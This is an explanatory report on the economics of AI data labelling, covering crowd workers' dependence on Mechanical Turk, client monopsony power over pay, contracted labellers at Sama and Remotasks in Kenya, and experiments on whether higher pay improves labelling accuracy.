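How much workers depend on platforms varies greatly with who was surveyed. The World Bank found that about 10% of microworkers were main earners. In the ILO researchers' survey in Kenya, platform work was the main source of income for 67% of platform workers. In the survey by Wood and colleagues, 61% said online work was their main occupation.

These figures do not necessarily conflict, since most of the World Bank's respondents did microwork for only a few hours a week. The two measures may also cover different people, because someone who lives mainly on platform work is not the household's main earner if their spouse earns more.

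Even a small share of main earners may do much of the work. If ten of them worked 40 hours a week and 90 others worked five, the main earners would put in 47% of the hours.

Workers may also come to depend on platforms gradually. For *Understanding Indian Crowdworkers* (2014), Gupta, Crabtree and colleagues spent five months in 2013 studying people in India who mostly worked on Mechanical Turk. They collected 68 survey responses, conducted 29 interviews and observed 12 people at work. They described workers in their first nine months as novices who were still learning how to get tasks. After a year or two, workers had favourite clients and usually combined crowd work with another job. They became experts after at least two or three years, and crowd work was most experts' main source of income.

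This doesn't mean that most beginners come to depend on the platform. Gupta and colleagues did not follow individual workers over time, and those who earned too little to continue would have left before they became experts. The researchers also started from a list of workers who had contacted Xerox, a former client, to ask a question, complain or request more work, and these workers were probably more committed than most.

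The Indian workers arranged their days around American clients. A recent graduate in Hyderabad started at about seven in the evening and usually worked until one or two in the morning, or until three or four if a large batch of tasks appeared. Some people worked 56 hours a week. Those who worked more than 40 said they could do so only because relatives cooked and took over their chores. Workers were proud of having American clients, and some shared their approval ratings on social networks. But many saw crowd work as a stopgap and would have preferred a regular job.

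Family can limit a worker's choices as well as support them. *The Macro Frames of Microwork* (Gurumurthy, Zainab and Sanjay, 2021) draws on interviews with Indian women on Mechanical Turk and traces their work to both economic need and their families' approval. If a woman's family accepts only work that she can do at home, a better-paid office job nearby does little to reduce her dependence on the platform.

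Low local wages can also make workers dependent on a platform. The better the platform pays compared with local work, the more a worker would lose without the account, so workers can be well paid by local standards and still depend heavily on the platform.

Both kinds of dependence affect how workers deal with clients. Workers with savings or other work can avoid a task with confusing instructions, while those who need the money that week may take it and risk their rating. Wood and colleagues found that freelancers with several clients felt less pressure to work harder and could more easily replace a client they lost.

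Workers in India also depended on Amazon for access to their earnings. *Turking in a Global Labour Market* (Martin, O'Neill and colleagues, 2016) reports that Amazon did not offer them electronic payments until March 2015. At about the same time, the researchers heard rumours that Amazon was closing Indian accounts on a large scale. A perfect rating would not have protected a worker from such a closure, and Amazon disclosed so little that the researchers could not check the rumours.

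### How much power do clients have over pay?

Crowd workers can turn down any task, and Mechanical Turk had tens of thousands of clients, so a client that paid badly might be expected to attract nobody. Economists test this by measuring the elasticity of labour supply to a single client, which is the percentage change in the number of people willing to work for it when it changes its pay by 1%. In a highly competitive market the figure would be very large, because workers would leave a client that paid slightly less than the others. A client that can cut pay and keep most of its workers has what economists call monopsony power.

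Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated this elasticity for Mechanical Turk in two ways. In one, they checked whether better-paid batches of tasks disappeared faster, using data on about 645,000 batches posted between 2014 and 2017. Since better-paid tasks might also be longer or duller, they used machine learning to adjust for the tasks' wording, the size of the batch and many other details. This gave an elasticity of about 0.08.

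They also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random. In two, people who had just finished a small task could do more of the same for a randomly chosen payment. In the other three, the researchers recruited people who wanted to hear about future work, then showed the same task to different groups at different rates. Nobody could see what the other groups were offered.

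| Task | Decision | Pay offered | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing text in Tagalog | Continue | 10 to 25 cents | 0.23 |
| Marking old census sheets | Continue | 5 to 15 cents | 0.05 |
| Spotting differences | Start | 50 cents or $1.50 | 0.05 |
| Classifying product reviews | Start | 3, 4 or 5 cents | 0.07 |
| Thinking of uses for a brick | Start | 0, 5 or 25 cents | 0.12 |

The task closest to data labelling was classifying reviews as positive or negative. Of the 600 people in each of the three groups, 357 accepted the task at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. Only 14 more people accepted at the highest rate than at the lowest, although it paid two-thirds more, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

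The average elasticity across the five experiments was 0.14, with more weight given to the more precise estimates. The later version of the paper, by Dube and colleagues (2020), gives a figure of around 0.1. At that level, a client who cut pay by 10% would lose about 1% of its workers, and one who halved it would lose about 7%.

The effect on pay follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a finished task is worth p to the client, who pays w for it. A lower w leaves more profit on each task but attracts fewer workers. If the elasticity is e, the most profitable payment is:

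w = p × e/(1 + e)

The client would pay 91% of what the task was worth if the elasticity were 10, and 9% if it were 0.1. Dube and colleagues use a fuller version of this formula, in which e is the sum of the elasticities for starting and for continuing. If the sum is 0.2, for example, the client pays 17%. They conclude that workers received less than 20% of the value they produced.

This conclusion is much weaker than the evidence for the elasticity, because nobody measured what the tasks were worth to clients. The 20% figure is what a client would pay if it knew how little workers responded to pay and took full advantage of it. Many clients evidently did not, since Hara and colleagues found that the average client paid far more than most workers earned. Universities, for instance, may pay more because they think it fair.

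The experiments have other limitations. People who had asked to hear about future work may have been unusually keen, since about half of those offered nothing for the brick task did it anyway. An extra cent or two may also be too little for workers to think about, but the estimates were also low for tasks that paid over a dollar. Most workers on Mechanical Turk were American, and Dube and colleagues did not estimate a separate elasticity for developing countries, so it is unclear how strongly a labeller in India would have responded to a pay cut.

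Clients had a lot of power even though workers could see thousands of tasks on the site. Dube and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that workers had different tastes and found tasks hard to compare. The site listed the payment for each task but could not sort tasks by hourly pay, and workers also had to guess how reliably each client approved work.

Approval ratings probably made that last problem worse, although the experiments did not test this. In the example of the 50 rejected tasks, the worker lost over $50 because of one unreliable client. A worker whose client always approves their work may sensibly stay for 8 cents a task rather than try an unknown client offering 10.

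### Workers' ratings of clients

If workers stay with low-paying clients because they can't tell which others to trust, better information about clients should help. According to *Voices of Workers* (2022), Silberman and Irani posted an open-ended survey as a paid task on Mechanical Turk, asking workers about their daily concerns in order to draw up a workers' bill of rights. They then built Turkopticon, a website and browser extension that workers could use to rate clients on pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication.

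Silberman and Irani report that by January 2016, 56,000 people had opened accounts and users had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 clients, an average of about seven per client. A worker could look up a client before accepting a task and avoid those whom others had accused of rejecting good work.

Turkopticon let workers rate clients, but it did not give them equal power. Mechanical Turk automatically shut a worker out of a client's tasks if the worker's approval rating fell below the client's minimum. A client with a low Turkopticon rating could still post tasks, and workers who were not among the extension's roughly 35,000 users might accept them without knowing about the rating.

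Workers in India had less access to some of this shared knowledge. Administrators of Turker Nation, a forum for Mechanical Turk workers, told Martin and colleagues that the forum had banned all Indian workers after repeated requests for good tasks or for help with suspended accounts, along with some abuse. The researchers thought some Indian workers had wrongly believed the forum had influence over Amazon.

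Warnings about bad clients also don't help workers after a client has rejected their work. *Taking A HIT* therefore proposed that the platform alert workers and clients when a task was broken, return rejected work so that the worker could fix it, and let workers dispute rejections as a group. If the client with the faulty instructions had been able to return the 50 tasks for correction, the worker might have kept the $5 and the 97% rating.

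## What do contracted labellers depend on instead of a public rating?

Outsourcing firms score their contracted labellers' work privately and use the scores to help decide whose contract to renew. Clients have no approval rating to look up for each labeller. Renewal also depends on the firm's client continuing to supply work. Most of the evidence comes from Kenya, and some of it concerns content moderators, whom the same firms often employ.

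### Scores inside the firm

The Aapti Institute and GIZ's 2026 report on algorithmic management drew on 38 interviews with experts, three group discussions and earlier publications. Many of the experts were academics, campaigners or union organisers, so the report is a good guide to the methods firms use but does not show how common each one is. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) uses evidence from workers themselves, collected through direct approaches and a confidential survey sent through encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups. AlgorithmWatch does not give the number of replies, and people with complaints were probably more likely to answer.

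Workers told AlgorithmWatch that their firms recorded tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed, idle time and attendance. The firms used these figures to decide bonuses, shifts, discipline and contract renewals.

A firm can measure accuracy by having a reviewer check a sample of each labeller's work and counting how often the two agree. In the case of the neighbour's dog, a labeller who picks answer A loses a point if the reviewer would have picked B, whoever is right. Chance also affects the score. Suppose a firm expects 95% agreement and a labeller agrees with reviewers 96% of the time in the long run. The labeller will still fall below 95% in nearly a third of checks if each covers 50 labels, and in about 11% if each covers 500.

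Labellers also have to be fast. One expert told the Aapti Institute about a limit of 50 seconds per task, and a participant in one of the group discussions said workers were not allowed a single mistake. These are individual accounts of unnamed firms, but they show how speed and accuracy can conflict, especially on difficult items. A moderator from Tigray, in Ethiopia, told AlgorithmWatch he had to judge ambiguous material about the war in his own region. It was often hard to tell hate speech from news reporting, but he had to decide instantly. He said this affected workers' scores and bonuses.

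Targets can also depend on colleagues. According to Fairwork, Sama introduced software that calculates daily targets from the team's average performance, intending to keep them achievable in standard hours. But an average is an awkward target, because some of the team will always be below it unless everyone works at the same speed.

Suppose five labellers finish 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 tasks a day, an average of 100. If the slowest two speed up to 100 and the others don't change, the average rises to 106, and three people are now below it. If the fastest two slow down to 100 instead, the average falls to 94. Which happens depends on the rewards for beating the target and the penalties for missing it. Nobody appears to have published Sama's targets over time, so we can't tell whether they rose.

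One Sama worker told Fairwork that missing targets could lead to a formal warning, and that missing them repeatedly could lead to a meeting with the personnel department. Another, who had worked there since 2021, said the firm renewed contracts according to performance scores.

Human supervisors, as well as software, manage contracted labellers. Workers at Sama described supervisors who frequently walked the floor, which some found oppressive. But a supervisor can also make exceptions, whereas a crowd worker on Mechanical Turk had nobody to ask for one. An expert told the Aapti Institute about a worker under strain who was able to discuss a lighter workload with a supervisor.

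### How an internal score differs from an approval rating

| | Approval rating on Mechanical Turk | Internal score at an outsourcing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Any client on the platform | The firm's managers |
| Can the worker appeal? | Only by asking the client to reconsider | Through a supervisor or a grievance process, if there is one |
| Can the worker take it elsewhere? | To other clients, but not to other platforms | No |
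| What does a bad one cost? | Payment for rejected work and access to some tasks | A bonus, a better shift or the next contract |

A low score harms a contracted labeller most if it prevents their contract from being renewed. A labeller on Sama's lowest salary who was not renewed would lose about $238 in the first month, and the same each month until they found other work. By comparison, the 50 unfair rejections in the earlier example cost a crowd worker about $58. Losing a bonus matters less than losing a renewal, since a junior labeller on Sama's project for OpenAI who exceeded every target took home only about 9% more than one on the minimum.

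This also makes appeals risky. Sama has a grievance process and a channel for whistleblowers, but workers told Fairwork they feared that a complaint would count against them when their contracts came up for renewal. Sama promised safeguards to keep complaints separate from renewal decisions, but had not finished putting them in place when Fairwork published its assessment. A labeller's appeal may go to the people who decide whether to keep them, whereas an appeal on Mechanical Turk, though unlikely to succeed, went to only one of thousands of clients.

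Private scores may help beginners by making outsourcing firms more willing to hire people with no record. Pallais argued that clients on oDesk gain little from trying out beginners, because rivals can then hire them. An outsourcing firm has less of this problem. Other firms can't see which of its labellers are accurate, so it can keep more of the benefit of training them. The same secrecy also makes it hard for labellers to leave.

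### Short contracts and benching

New workers at Sama start on a training contract of up to ten days and then move to a fixed-term one. In 2023 Sama promised to make one-year contracts the default, but two years later Fairwork found that it had not. An image labeller said her contract came up for renewal every six months. As of October 2025, Sama did not give permanent contracts even to people who had worked there for several years.

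Sama started matching contract lengths to project lengths. This spares people on long projects from repeated renewals, but their jobs still end when the client's project ends.

Between contracts, Sama may bench a labeller without pay. A former moderator at a large US-based outsourcing firm in Nairobi told AlgorithmWatch that the firm had benched her for months more than once. A colleague said the firm benched her too and never called her back.

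Benched labellers and crowd workers without tasks both earn nothing, but a crowd worker can look for tasks on another platform, while a benched labeller who takes another job may lose their place. For example, a labeller might have to choose between a job paying KES 20,000 a month and a two-month wait for a possible return to Sama's lowest monthly salary of KES 30,805. Over six months, the other job would pay KES 120,000. Waiting would pay KES 123,220 if the firm were certain to recall the labeller, but only KES 61,610 on average if the chance were one in two. Waiting therefore makes financial sense only if a recall is nearly certain, and the firm knows much more than the labeller about how likely it is.

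Benching also affects people who are still at work. Workers told Fairwork that fear of the bench made them work longer hours and stopped them from speaking up about problems. Sama pays no severance when it does not renew a fixed-term contract, so it can cut staff cheaply by waiting for contracts to run out.

### Meta's contract with Sama

Even a labeller with excellent scores can lose their job if the client leaves. Meta first hired Sama in 2017, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026). In 2019 Daniel Motaung led an attempt to form a union among Sama's Facebook moderators. Sama dismissed him and wrote in the dismissal letter that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

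By early 2026, Sama's labellers in Nairobi were describing images and video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses recorded. In late February, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that the workers had seen footage of people having sex, undressing, using the toilet or handling bank details. Meta ended the contract less than two months later. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 people six days' notice of redundancy, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*.

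Meta said that Sama "don't meet our standards", but declined to say which standards or when it had assessed them. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that Meta had not told it of any failure. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama tried and failed to save the jobs by talking to Meta. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers for speaking out. Meta had not responded to that allegation when The Next Web published its article.

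The timing fits Wambalo's account, but it would also fit if Meta had lost confidence in how Sama handled private footage. The two explanations may overlap, because if the standard Meta had in mind was confidentiality, Sama failed to meet it when its workers talked to journalists. Outsiders would need to see the contract and the companies' correspondence to know Meta's reason.

The 1,108 workers who lost their jobs were roughly a third of Sama's Kenyan workforce, which Fairwork had put at over 3,000 the year before. According to TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi After Meta Ends*, Sama said that "a significant number" of them worked on the cancelled project, which suggests that some did not.

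In April Sama said it would continue to label data and evaluate models, but by November it was closing down. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the firm told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits, though losing such a large contract probably also hurt it.

Vota once promoted this kind of digital work as a way out of poverty, but now argues that the development organisations that backed it never accounted for the risk that a client would leave.

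### Remotasks leaves Kenya

On managed platforms, the company that assigns the work can leave. In March 2024, Remotasks emailed users in Kenya that it would end operations there on 8 March and had removed them from their projects, according to K24 TV. People who tried to log in found themselves blocked. The Standard's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* quotes a user who said their account had closed with a balance of $45. That was about 41 hours' work at $1.1 an hour, the average that ILO researchers found for Kenyan platform workers after counting unpaid time.

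Remotasks promised in the email to pay for completed work, but workers say they still lost money. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which publishes workers' own accounts, describes people who could no longer access their earnings. One of them, Chris, could not pay the rent and went to stay with a friend.

Workers had other complaints about unpaid earnings. Ephantus Kanyugi, who worked for Remotasks, told CBS News that the company would close workers' accounts the day before payday and accuse them of violating a policy. Remotasks replied that it had paid for any work done "in line with our community guidelines".

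This denial does not necessarily contradict Kanyugi. The company decided what counted as a violation, so it could close an account, withhold the money and still say it had paid for all acceptable work. The denial is harder to reconcile with the claim that people who had broken no rule lost their balances when the platform left Kenya. Payment records would help settle the question, but neither side appears to have published any.

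Remotasks could leave so quickly because its Kenyan workers did their tasks online. The Aapti Institute points out that companies that manage workers online can easily enter and leave countries. An outsourcing firm has offices, managers and employees with legal rights, which make leaving slower and more expensive.

### Does the experience count elsewhere?

Losing a job does less harm if other employers value the experience, but many labellers doubt that theirs is valued. One told AlgorithmWatch that he had numerous CVs for online tasks but in effect "no CV", and an accounting graduate said eight years of data work had not led to another profession. AlgorithmWatch also says that non-compete clauses, which restrict work for competitors, make it harder to leave.

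Confidentiality agreements may make this worse. Sama's contracts typically included them, according to The Next Web. A labeller who can't name the client or share examples of the work has little to show a new employer.

The randomised trial in Nairobi is evidence against the most pessimistic view, since people who had left Sama earned more than people who had never worked there, although that comparison was not randomised. Vota adds that the people in the trial left one at a time. In April 2026, over a thousand people with similar skills lost their jobs in Nairobi, and nobody has measured how they fared afterwards.

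Sama's own surveys of former workers don't help much. According to Vota, an outside audit in 2016 found that only 32% of the former workers sampled had completed a survey. The claim that 85% of former workers were still working or studying came from a survey of the same design. If its response rate was also 32%, the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 95%, depending on how many of those who did not reply were working or studying.

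Working for Sama probably helped some people find better jobs, at least when they could choose when to leave, which suggests that some other employers do recognise the experience.

### What employment adds

Employment gives contracted labellers reliable pay and benefits that crowd workers did not have. Fairwork found that Sama paid its workers reliably and on time, whereas the Egyptian crowd worker mentioned earlier waited 39 days for one payment to reach PayPal. Sama's workers on fixed-term contracts also had private health insurance and annual, sick and parental leave, while a crowd worker who was ill for two weeks earned nothing. New mothers at Sama did not have to work night shifts for at least five months after returning to work.

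But workers on casual contracts had neither the leave nor the insurance, and fixed-term workers lost their benefits as well as their wages when they were benched. During Fairwork's assessment, Sama updated its leave policy so that people it rehired in Kenya would get paid sick leave immediately if they had previously worked there for at least two consecutive months.

A worker with a legal employer also has someone to hold responsible. When Sama cut jobs in April 2026, it had to follow Kenyan redundancy law, and it promised counselling and help with the transition. Remotasks users, by contrast, received an email. But redundancy law does little for workers whose contracts the firm lets lapse, and collecting money from a firm in liquidation may be hard.

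In exchange, employees give up some choice over what they work on. Crowd workers could turn down any task, but an expert on content moderation told the Aapti Institute that moderators could not skip any item in their queue, however disturbing. Managed platforms may allow more freedom. In the AFP report published by Dawn, Scale AI said it always warned workers about sensitive topics and let them stop a task whenever they chose.

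A contract with an outsourcing firm is probably better than crowd work for someone who needs a steady income, at least while the contract lasts. But losing it may do more harm than losing crowd work, because Kenyan contracted labellers were more likely than platform workers to rely on labelling as their main income.

### How far the platform findings apply

Contracted labellers are even less able than crowd workers to take their record with them, because a high internal score is useful only inside one firm, while a high approval rating on Mechanical Turk was useful with every client there. Either record can also disappear. Crowd workers lost their ratings when Mechanical Turk closed, and labellers' scores at Sama will lose their value when the firm closes.

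Low scores can still shut contracted labellers out of work. An outsourcing firm can decline to renew a labeller's contract, which takes away all of their work at once, whereas Mechanical Turk's software blocked workers with low ratings from particular tasks.

Clients also have a different kind of power over contracted labellers than over crowd workers. In experiments on Mechanical Turk, Dube and colleagues found that few workers left a client who paid less. An outsourcing firm's client does not hire the labellers itself, so its power comes from negotiating the price and being able to withdraw the whole project. The experiments can't show how many labellers would leave a firm in Nairobi if it cut their pay.

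The finding that a long, good record protects crowd workers largely does not apply to contracted labellers. Fifty rejections hardly affected a crowd worker with 10,000 completed tasks, and losing one client out of thousands mattered little. A contracted labeller's good scores may help at the next renewal, but they can't make up for the loss of a client like Meta. Pallais's finding that a first review helps beginners get work from other clients does not apply either, because other employers never see the labeller's scores.

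Workers' warnings about bad clients are also less useful to contracted labellers. On Mechanical Turk, a worker who read a bad review of a client on Turkopticon could choose another client's task. A labeller at an outsourcing firm may have to quit the firm to avoid a client they distrust.

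## Does low pay lead to poor work on crowdsourcing platforms?

Low pay often doesn't lead to poor work. In several experiments on Mechanical Turk, workers who were paid more completed more tasks, but not more accurately. Higher pay improved accuracy mainly where trying harder made a difference and workers thought somebody would check their work.

Higher pay might attract more workers, get each of them to do more, make their work more accurate, or keep skilled workers from leaving. People often confuse these effects, but any of them can occur without the others. A client that doubles its pay might finish a project in a day instead of a week and get labels with just as many mistakes.

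### Attracting workers and getting more work done

Very low pay can leave a task with few workers willing to do it. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* describes a learning experiment that offered 25 cents a person. Over 12 hours, one participant completed it, and two others gave up after the first block.

This seems to conflict with the experiments that Dube and colleagues reanalysed, in which the payment barely affected how many people accepted a task. The results may differ because of how workers found the tasks. Someone browsing Mechanical Turk could sort the list by payment and never reach the 25-cent tasks, whereas people in some of those experiments received an invitation to one particular task.

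Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran what appears to be one of those experiments, in which people spotted differences between pictures for a basic payment of 50 cents or $1.50. They invited four groups of 200 people, and the number who finished did not differ significantly between the groups. This result isn't separate evidence for what Dube and colleagues found, but the experiment also measured accuracy.

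In 2009, Mason and Watts published the best-known experiment on whether higher pay improves the quality of crowd work. In a talk covered by The Penn Gazette, Watts explained that workers put traffic-camera photographs in the right order, at one of three rates of pay and several levels of difficulty. Workers on higher rates did more of the work, but no more accurately.

Mason and Watts thought the reason was anchoring, the tendency to judge a value by the first number one sees. Workers on higher pay also believed the work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others and had no extra reason to take care. The form of payment did matter, since paying workers for meeting a quota produced better work, for less money, than an equivalent payment for each piece.

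### Pay and accuracy

*Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review of the platform's use in research, reports that other researchers also found that accuracy did not rise with pay. Ho and colleagues suspected that some of the earlier tasks were so easy that people did them well even for very little pay, or came with instructions that made the required standard clear. They therefore looked for a task that people could do badly.

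Workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes, and listed the ones they found. Everyone accepted the task for 50 cents. One group then learned that they would get another dollar whatever they did. A second group would get the dollar only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. A control group was told nothing about a bonus. All 1,000 participants were in the United States.

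Both groups with a bonus found an average of 1.3 more of the 20 mistakes than the control group. So paying more improved the work even when the bonus was unconditional, although the gain was modest for three times the money. The conditional bonus cost about 36 cents for each extra mistake found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional one, because not everyone earned it.

In a follow-up with 451 workers, a conditional bonus of 5 cents made little or no difference, but workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus. Ho and colleagues think an earlier experiment found no benefit from bonuses because it offered only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment.

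The picture task gave similar results. Workers looked at 20 pairs of images, ten of them identical, and decided which pairs differed. People offered $1.50 got more pairs right than people offered 50 cents. A third group, offered 50 cents plus a dollar for getting 80% right, did best.

Ho and colleagues tested fear of rejection as one possible reason why a plain pay rise helped here but not in Mason and Watts's study. In the proofreading experiment, they promised half the workers the basic payment if they found at least one mistake, and there was always one in the first two lines. In the control group, workers with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it, and in the group with the unconditional bonus they found 1.3 fewer. Workers without the promise had evidently been taking extra care in case the client rejected their work, and a higher payment gives them more to lose.

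In the third group, where workers could earn a bonus for accuracy, guaranteeing the basic payment made no significant difference. This suggests that clients don't need to keep workers insecure to get good work. They could guarantee the basic payment and reward good work separately. The average cost was 96 cents a worker with the guarantee and 97 cents without it.

Fear of rejection may also explain why low pay did little harm to work quality in a longer experiment. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* describes 359 Mechanical Turk workers who did repeated tasks at different rates of pay, some of whom received rises. Neither their starting pay nor the rises substantially affected their performance. The researchers' explanation is that workers do a good job even when they are unhappy with the pay, because the client might otherwise reject their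 work.

Many workers believe that pay affects their care more than these experiments suggest. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* quotes one who said that people try to earn a decent hourly rate, so "if the hit [task] is underpaid, they will probably rush through". Litman, in *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk*, found some support for this across 30 studies. People on low pay spent less time on each question and were more likely to abandon the task.

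Rushing doesn't always do measurable harm. Litman also found that pay didn't affect the reliability of survey answers, meaning how consistently people answer questions about the same thing. A person can answer a short questionnaire quickly and consistently, but would probably miss spelling mistakes when reading an article at the same speed. *Are We The Baddies?* (2025) argues that researchers who complain about poor data from crowd workers should look at what they pay. The experiments support this for some tasks only, although the paper also argues for better pay on ethical grounds.

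### Keeping skilled workers

In the longer experiment, lower pay made people more likely to drop out but did not make their work worse. This matters for projects that need the same workers for weeks, because the client has to find and train replacements for those who leave.

Low pay could also lower quality by driving away better workers, an effect that most of these experiments would miss. Suppose a client has ten workers, of whom five get 95% of labels right and five get 75%, for an average of 85%. If three of the better workers leave for a client that pays more, the average among the remaining seven falls to about 81%, even though nobody has become less careful. An experiment that gives each person one task at one rate of pay will not detect this.

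It is unclear whether the better workers are the first to leave. They have more choice, since clients could reserve tasks for people with high approval ratings. The review of research on Mechanical Turk reports that people with ratings of at least 95% were more likely to pass attention checks. But dropping out of an experiment doesn't show that a worker was skilled. To test the fourth claim, researchers would have to measure workers' accuracy first, then vary their pay and see who stayed.

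### Are workers in poorer countries less accurate?

Based on spot checks, Anthropic's researchers judged the work of people outside the United States to be considerably worse. In the summer of 2018, several academic researchers reported a sudden rise in nonsensical survey answers from Mechanical Turk. According to *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, the problem came from people abroad who hid their location to take surveys meant for Americans. Many of them gave much poorer answers.

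Foreign workers who take US-only surveys are a bad sample of foreign workers, because they have all got round the location rule and are answering questions written for US residents. O'Brochta and Parikh, in *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, surveyed workers in India and found that only 3% claimed to be in the United States. When they dropped the requirement to be in the United States and admitted only workers with Amazon's "master" qualification, Indian workers were more likely to report their location correctly. So the restriction probably caused some of the bad data.

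Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, measured how consistently American and Indian workers answered questionnaires at different rates of pay. According to the review of Mechanical Turk, pay made no significant difference among Americans. Among Indians, consistency rose when pay went above the local minimum wage but fell again when it went far above it. Both changes were very small, and the review suggests they could be due to chance. Answering a questionnaire consistently is also quite different from labelling data accurately, so this is weak evidence about labelling in either country.

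Bonuses may also affect workers differently in different countries. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* reanalysed an experiment in which American and Indian workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Everyone got a dollar. Some could earn more by pressing faster, for example a cent for every 100 presses, while others got encouragement instead, such as being told how well most participants did. Money worked better than encouragement, and its advantage was larger among Americans. The experiments by Ho and colleagues used only American workers, so their bonuses might have had a different effect in India.

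#### The lamp experiment in Bangalore

None of these studies covers people with little schooling and a low income, whom critics of cheap labelling often have in mind. Such people were rare on Mechanical Turk. In *Evaluating and Improving the Usability of Mechanical Turk for Low-Income Workers*, Khanna, Ratan and colleagues (2010) surveyed 200 of its Indian workers and found that nearly 80% had a degree. Fewer than 3% had both the modest schooling and the low income that interested the researchers.

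They therefore recruited 49 people from an office's support staff and a charity's computer training centre in Bangalore. The participants had an average of 12 years of education, mostly in a local language, and could use a computer. Only three had ever seen Mechanical Turk. Each had up to 30 minutes to go through 20 pictures and draw a box around the lamp in each one, or tick a checkbox if there was no lamp.

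The researchers divided them into five groups, each with a different version of the task:

| Version | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Original site and instructions, in English | 0% |
| The same, translated word for word into Kannada | 0% |
| Original site in English, with a Kannada video | 40% |
| New design, with Kannada text | 66% |
| New design, with a Kannada video | 63% |

Nobody who used the original site drew a box correctly, even when the text was translated into their own language. The new design removed unrelated links and set out the instructions in numbered steps with pictures. The researchers also wrote its text directly in simple Kannada instead of translating the English. An employer who saw only the first group's results might have concluded that these people could not do the work.

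The groups had only nine or ten people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 0% and 66% is too large to be due to chance. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which part of the new design helped most.

Even 66% accuracy is not very high. The main remaining problem was failure to recognise lamps, which spoiled about 19% of the images. Boxes that were too large spoiled another 11%, and participants skipped 4.5%. (Khanna and colleagues describe the first two figures as shares of the errors, but the three add up to roughly the overall failure rate, so they are probably shares of all images.) Some pictures showed luxury hotels or Western bedrooms with unfamiliar lamps. In an earlier session, one participant had mistaken a Western kitchen for a bedroom because it had no vegetables or gas stove. But some pictures were simply hard,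 and even one of the researchers mistakenly drew a box around a vacuum cleaner.

The work still paid poorly with the better design. Of the 20 people who used the new design, eight got at least 75% of the images right, the level of accuracy the researchers assumed a client would accept. At the usual rate of 5 cents for 20 images, the typical worker in this group would have earned 41 cents an hour, about half of what the employed participants averaged in their ordinary jobs.

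#### Typing handwritten words in Marathi and Hindi

In *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings* (2019), Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues gave people in rural India a task that suited what they already knew. The participants, who were new to digital devices and read mainly local languages, used an Android app to type out handwritten Marathi or Hindi words that somebody needed in digital form. Over two weeks they got 96.7% of the words right, and the researchers judged that a platform using such workers could perform about as well as a professional transcription firm.

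This shows that people with little experience of computers can produce accurate data when the language and the device suit them. The villagers' accuracy can't be compared directly with that of office staff in Bangalore, because reading a word in one's own language is a different task from finding a half-hidden lamp.

The trial was one of those that led to Karya, an Indian platform for data work on smartphones. The World Bank, citing the company's website, reports that Karya has reached 35,000 people in rural India since 2017 and puts its pay at 20 times the minimum wage. The trial's accuracy result comes from a suitable task, and it doesn't show whether the same people would have made more mistakes for less money.

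Knowing a worker's country is therefore a poor substitute for testing the worker. None of these studies compared countries fairly, which would require giving each group the same kind of task, in its own language and with familiar content.

### Gold questions and repeated labelling

Clients rarely rely on pay alone to ensure good work. They often hide a few questions with known answers (gold questions) in each batch and use a worker's answers to them to estimate the quality of the rest.

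Suppose a batch of 50 yes-or-no questions includes five gold questions, whose answers the client already knows, and the client accepts only batches with all five right. A worker who guesses has a 3% chance of passing, but a careful worker who is right 95% of the time will fail nearly a quarter of the time. If the client allows one mistake, about 98% of careful workers' batches pass, and so do 19% of the guessers'. More gold questions would separate the two groups better, but the client would have to pay for more answers it already has.

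The other common check is to give the same item to several people and take the majority answer. If each is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority of three people will be right 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. Voting helps much less on hard questions, where if each person is right only 60% of the time, a vote among three raises this to 65%. It also fails when most of the people share the same misunderstanding, because they outvote anyone who has the right answer.

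Repeated labelling gives clients a reason not to raise pay. A client with 15 cents to spend on each item can pay one worker 15 cents or three workers 5 cents each. In the first example, the higher payment would have to raise a worker's accuracy from 80% to 90% to match the three workers' vote. In the proofreading experiment, tripling the payment raised the share of mistakes found by only 6.5 percentage points. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why a client might prefer three cheap labels to a single well-paid one.

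Workers change their behaviour when they know about a check, and how the client describes the check also affects them. In another version of the proofreading task, with 585 workers, Ho and colleagues offered one group a dollar for finding five mistakes and a second group a dollar for finding 25% of the mistakes that others had found. Each article contained 20 mistakes, so the two targets were almost the same. But the second group found an average of 1.9 more, perhaps because they did not know how many they needed and kept looking to be safe.

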